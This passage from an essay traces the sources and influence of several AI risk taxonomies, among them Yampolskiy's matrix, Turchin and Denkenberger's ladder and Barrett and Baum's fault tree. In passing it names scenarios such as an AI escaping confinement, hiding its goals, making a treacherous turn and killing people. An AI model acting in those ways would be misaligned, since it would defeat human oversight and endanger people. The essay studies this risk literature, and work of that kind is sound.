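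The claim is therefore correct if "pathway" means a cause, as it did for Yampolskiy, though he was adapting an older idea. In 1994, Landwehr and colleagues sorted security flaws in ordinary software by whether they were intentional and when they were introduced, and Yampolskiy did not cite them either. At the end of his paper, he described his work more modestly as "essentially a classified list" of ways an AI could become a safety problem.

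### Yampolskiy's sources

Citations roughly measure how much Yampolskiy drew on the community's writing. The table counts every in-text citation, so a work he cited six times counts six times.

| Authors | Citations | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, alone or with others | 13 | Six of the eight cells and the conclusion |
| Turchin | 8 | Abstract, cells d, e, g and h, conclusion |
| Bostrom | 4 | Introduction, cells c and h, conclusion |
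| Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein, all of MIRI | 3 | Cells a, c and d |

Yampolskiy cited Turchin eight times, more than anyone except himself. Six of the citations refer to the map and one to the IEET reprint of the post about it, so seven lead back to one piece of work. The eighth is to a 2013 LessWrong post in which Turchin discussed the risk of downloading an alien AI from a radio signal.

The three citations of MIRI authors understate the institute's influence, because some of the community's arguments reached Yampolskiy through Turchin, who had taken many of his ideas from Yudkowsky. For example, Yampolskiy cited Turchin for the danger that a self-improving AI would need ever more resources and harm life on Earth by acquiring them, an argument Omohundro had already made in 2008.

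The two cells on deliberate harm, which Yampolskiy considered the most important part of his paper, drew least on the singularitarian community. He did not cite Turchin in them. His sources included philosophers who had written about "artificial evil", a military journal, the campaign against autonomous weapons, and a news report about a program that bought drugs and a fake passport online. Cell a opens with a long quotation from his own 2012 article on confining AI. He also cited Soares and Fallenstein in that cell, but only for the problem of misaligned goals, which he was contrasting with malice.

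Cell e shows that an idea on a forum may have started elsewhere. Yampolskiy cited both Turchin's post about alien signals and a 2004 paper by Richard Carrigan, who had warned that such signals might need decontamination. Turchin later published a journal article on the subject.

### From map to article

Turchin has said that he converted the 2015 map into the 2018 article. The opening of *A Map* and the article's abstract use almost the same words to divide up AI's development. The table compares dangers that Turchin discussed in the post, or that Yampolskiy credited to the map, with how the 2018 article treats them.

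| Subject | 2015 map | 2018 article |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before self-improvement | Unlikely, but possible to imagine | 12 of the 26 filled cells |
| Takeoff | AI breaks out of confinement | Four stages of "young AI" |
| Goals after takeover | "Unfriendly", or friendly with flaws | "Non-aligned", "wrongly aligned", or aligned with malevolent people |
| Reasons to kill people | To be safe from them, to prevent rival AIs, to simplify the AI's picture of the world | The same reasons, as "novel routes" |
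| Wars between AIs | Included | Included, with an estimate of the first AI's lead |
| Conflict between parts of one AI | Included | Included among technical problems |
| Halting | Could happen very quickly | Late and improbable |
| AI doubts that it exists | "Existence uncertainty" | "Cartesian crisis" |
| Halting as a reason why we see no aliens | A partial explanation | Dropped |
| Bad goals appear before AI can hide them | Discussed, with doubts | Dropped |
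| Whose agency is at fault | Not mentioned in the post | Ten columns |

The largest change is a shift in emphasis toward narrow AI. In 2015 Turchin thought it unlikely that an AI would cause human extinction before it began to improve itself, and the map's picture of a dangerous AI was closer to the standard story. By 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger had filled more cells for narrow AI than for any other category. Several of their additions draw on works and events from the years in between, including a 2016 essay on an economy that no longer needs people, the ransomware epidemics of 2017, and a 2017 film about small killer drones.

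Turchin gave halting more space than any other danger in the 2015 post. He found it plausible that an AI might stop all visible activity within about ten years, as some do in a novel by Vernor Vinge. He also agreed in part with hitthelimit's suggestion that we see no alien civilisations because every sufficiently complex AI halts. The article keeps the technical and philosophical causes of halting but omits the argument about aliens. It also explains at more length why a halt would be dangerous, which a reader had already pointed out in a comment on the 2015 post.

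Turchin had discussed Goertzel's argument that an AI would probably acquire bad goals before it was clever enough to hide them, which would give people a short warning. Turchin replied that a goal can look harmless on a small scale and become deadly on a large one. For example, a thousand paperclips are useful, but 10³⁰ would be a catastrophe. The article leaves out this exchange, but Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy analysed a similar view of Goertzel's in 2017 under the name "sordid stumble".

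Turchin and Denkenberger's article called the map's three reasons for an AI to kill people "novel routes". The reasons may have been original to Turchin, but they had been in print for more than two years by then. Yampolskiy had repeated them in 2015 and credited Turchin.

The article also leaves some of its sources uncited. Its reference list of about 110 entries includes ten works that Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote, but neither the map nor hitthelimit. The halting problem had come partly from arguments with a Russian blogger, which the article does not mention.

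### The case that little was new

A small circle of people produced all three schemes. Yampolskiy thanked Baum for comments on his draft, and Turchin and Denkenberger thanked both Yampolskiy and Baum for "interesting ideas". Denkenberger, like Barrett and Baum, was affiliated with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Yampolskiy edited the book that contains Turchin and Denkenberger's companion chapter on military AI. Given these connections, which are normal in a young field, it is unsurprising that the schemes cover many of the same dangers.

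The ladder of AI power also has clear origins in the community. Turchin and Denkenberger presented the "young AI" stage as new, but they credited each of its parts to an earlier writer. They took the seed AI, the jailed AI and the hidden AI from works Yudkowsky published between 2001 and 2008, and the treacherous turn from Bostrom. The idea of a singleton ruling the Earth is also Bostrom's. Turchin and Denkenberger added the argument that a young AI would be short of time and would therefore choose crude methods.

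None of the schemes came with new observations or experiments. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker partly filled this gap in 2016 by collecting reported failures of real AI systems, and they predicted from these that failures would become steadily more frequent and more serious. The collection is useful evidence about how ordinary systems fail, but it is weaker evidence for the prediction, because the number of reports would also rise if people used more AI.

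The schemes also listed remote dangers beside likely ones without estimating the probability of either. Turchin and Denkenberger defended this practice by pointing out that anyone weighing hypotheses must first write down all the plausible ones. This is a reasonable first step, and listing remote dangers hardly distorts an estimate of the total risk, since twenty of them at 0.01% each add at most 0.2 percentage points. But twenty extra entries take up a lot of a reader's attention. The length of such a list is also not evidence of danger, because an author can always split one entry into three.

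### What was new

The objection is stronger against the schemes' content than against their form. It helps to judge separately whether each scheme contributed new dangers, a new structure, new readers and new uses.

| Scheme | Dangers | Structure | Readers | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's matrix | Few, but much more on malice | Cause and timing, adapted to AI | The most | Sorting risks and checking for gaps |
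| Turchin and Denkenberger's ladder | Some, mainly from narrow AI | Agency, added to the map's stages | Few | Few so far |
| Barrett and Baum's tree | Almost none | The most original | Specialists in risk | Comparing safety measures |

Yampolskiy's main addition to the list of dangers was criminals, saboteurs and hackers, whom Yudkowsky had largely set aside. Such attackers were familiar in computer security, and Yampolskiy called AI safety research a "sub-field of cybersecurity". Treating it that way would let researchers draw on several decades of experience with attackers. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, however, thought that failures of narrow AI, but not of general AI, were about as serious as failures of cybersecurity.

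Turchin and Denkenberger recovered dangers that they called "orphaned", such as a machine that gives subtly deadly advice, from a 1960s story by Lem. These dangers were by definition not new, but recovering them is worthwhile because an AI researcher is unlikely to look for hazards in old Polish books or Cold War writing about doomsday weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger's reference list includes seven works of fiction, the same number as works by Bostrom. Fiction can suggest a danger that nobody has studied, but it is not evidence that the danger is likely.

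Sorting by cause is a clearer advance, as a comparison with Özkural's goals shows. Suppose an AI starts taking electricity from a city. Engineers using Özkural's list might conclude that its goal is to maximise energy, but an AI with almost any ambitious goal could do the same, because it needs power to operate. Even if the engineers identified the goal correctly, they would not know how the AI acquired it. If a hacker had changed the goal, correcting it would help only until the next break-in. The engineers would also need to find the hacker, and Yampolskiy's question about the cause would lead them to look.

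The columns for agency similarly improve on Turchin's map, because a government can regulate a race between companies more easily than a stage of AI development.

Barrett and Baum changed the structure most. They took their dangers from earlier works but arranged them in a tree, which can show, as a list cannot, whether two failures must happen together or one is enough. They had to choose between these at each gate, and they could not do so for one. That undecided gate marks a gap in the theory that a reader of the earlier works could easily have missed.

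### Who took the schemes up

All three schemes appeared where academics could find and cite them, which is seldom true of posts on SL4 or LessWrong. Yampolskiy's paper benefited most, and it is the only one of the three that the MIT team reused. Publication alone cannot explain the difference, since all three had academic publishers. Yampolskiy's grid has eight cells and fits on one page, which probably makes it easier to reuse than a table of 80 cells or a tree with dozens of events.

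Burden's chapter on the history of the field divides it into an early speculative era, a more formal one from about 2000, and a modern one that began soon after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. All three schemes belong to the modern era, but the chapter mentions none of them. It describes a growing recognition that misaligned AI is not the only source of existential risk. It cites an essay on misuse by people that Holden Karnofsky published for the funder Open Philanthropy in May 2016, half a year after Yampolskiy's paper. It also cites a 2020 report on the effect of AI on nuclear stability, although Turchin and Denkenberger had discussed failures of nuclear control systems in 2018.

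The omission suggests that the schemes were not a turning point, but it does not prove that they had no influence, because a short history has to leave a lot out. Burden attributes the modern era mostly to advances in machine learning, new funding and experimental work, and the schemes offered no experiments. An essay from a large funder may also have redirected more research than a six-page workshop paper could.

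Later classifications have borrowed only partly from the schemes. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) acknowledges Yampolskiy's taxonomy and explains how its own differs. It sorts risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were united and whether they acted deliberately. The first and last questions are close to Turchin and Denkenberger's axis of agency. Critch and Russell also used fault-tree logic to make sure their categories covered every case, but for this they cited engineering works from 1961 to 1985 rather than Barrett and Baum, who had drawn on the same tradition.

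In Critch and Russell's most vivid scenario, the "production web", automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need human workers or customers, and eventually use up the land, water and air that people depend on. This scenario also has a predecessor in a similar economy that Turchin and Denkenberger included in 2018, citing Scott Alexander's 2016 essay. Critch and Russell worked out the steps in much more detail, including why each company would have to automate to keep up with its competitors.

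By 2025 the link to the earlier schemes had become indirect. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all people. It separates them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself. It cites Critch and Russell, but not Yampolskiy or Turchin and Denkenberger, and all six works in its reference list date from 2023 or later.

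Critch and Tsimerman started afresh, which let them avoid Yampolskiy's difficulty with dangers that fit several cells. They put the categories in a fixed order and place each scenario in the first one that fits. If an army starts a war of extermination and its AI then deliberately kills the survivors, the case goes under states, because states come before AI. Two readers who agree on the facts should therefore classify a scenario the same way. However, the count for AI leaves out every case in which a person also meant to kill.

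They also repeated some earlier work, apparently without knowing it. In their scenario of unintentional extinction, machines take over the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. Turchin and Denkenberger, who aimed in part to recover neglected dangers, had already included a similar decline in their own list. The later scenario does not refer to their work, and the resemblance does not prove that it drew on it.

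### What people could do with them

*TASRA* proposes that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case without doing either.

Yampolskiy's matrix is useful mainly for choosing interventions, since different causes often call for different safeguards. Researchers have also used it as a checklist and as a starting point for coding risks, and Yudkowsky's table or Özkural's goals would have been little help for either. The ladder is better at revealing risks, especially those from narrow and young AI, and its agency columns indicate who should act. Few people seem to have used it for either purpose, although a 2019 study went through Turchin's pathways looking for remedies.

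Barrett and Baum's tree is little help in finding new risks, but it is the best of the schemes for justifying an intervention, because it shows where a safety measure takes effect and what else must fail before a catastrophe happens. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy also used it to compare how much each disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel mattered, which no earlier list of dangers would have allowed.
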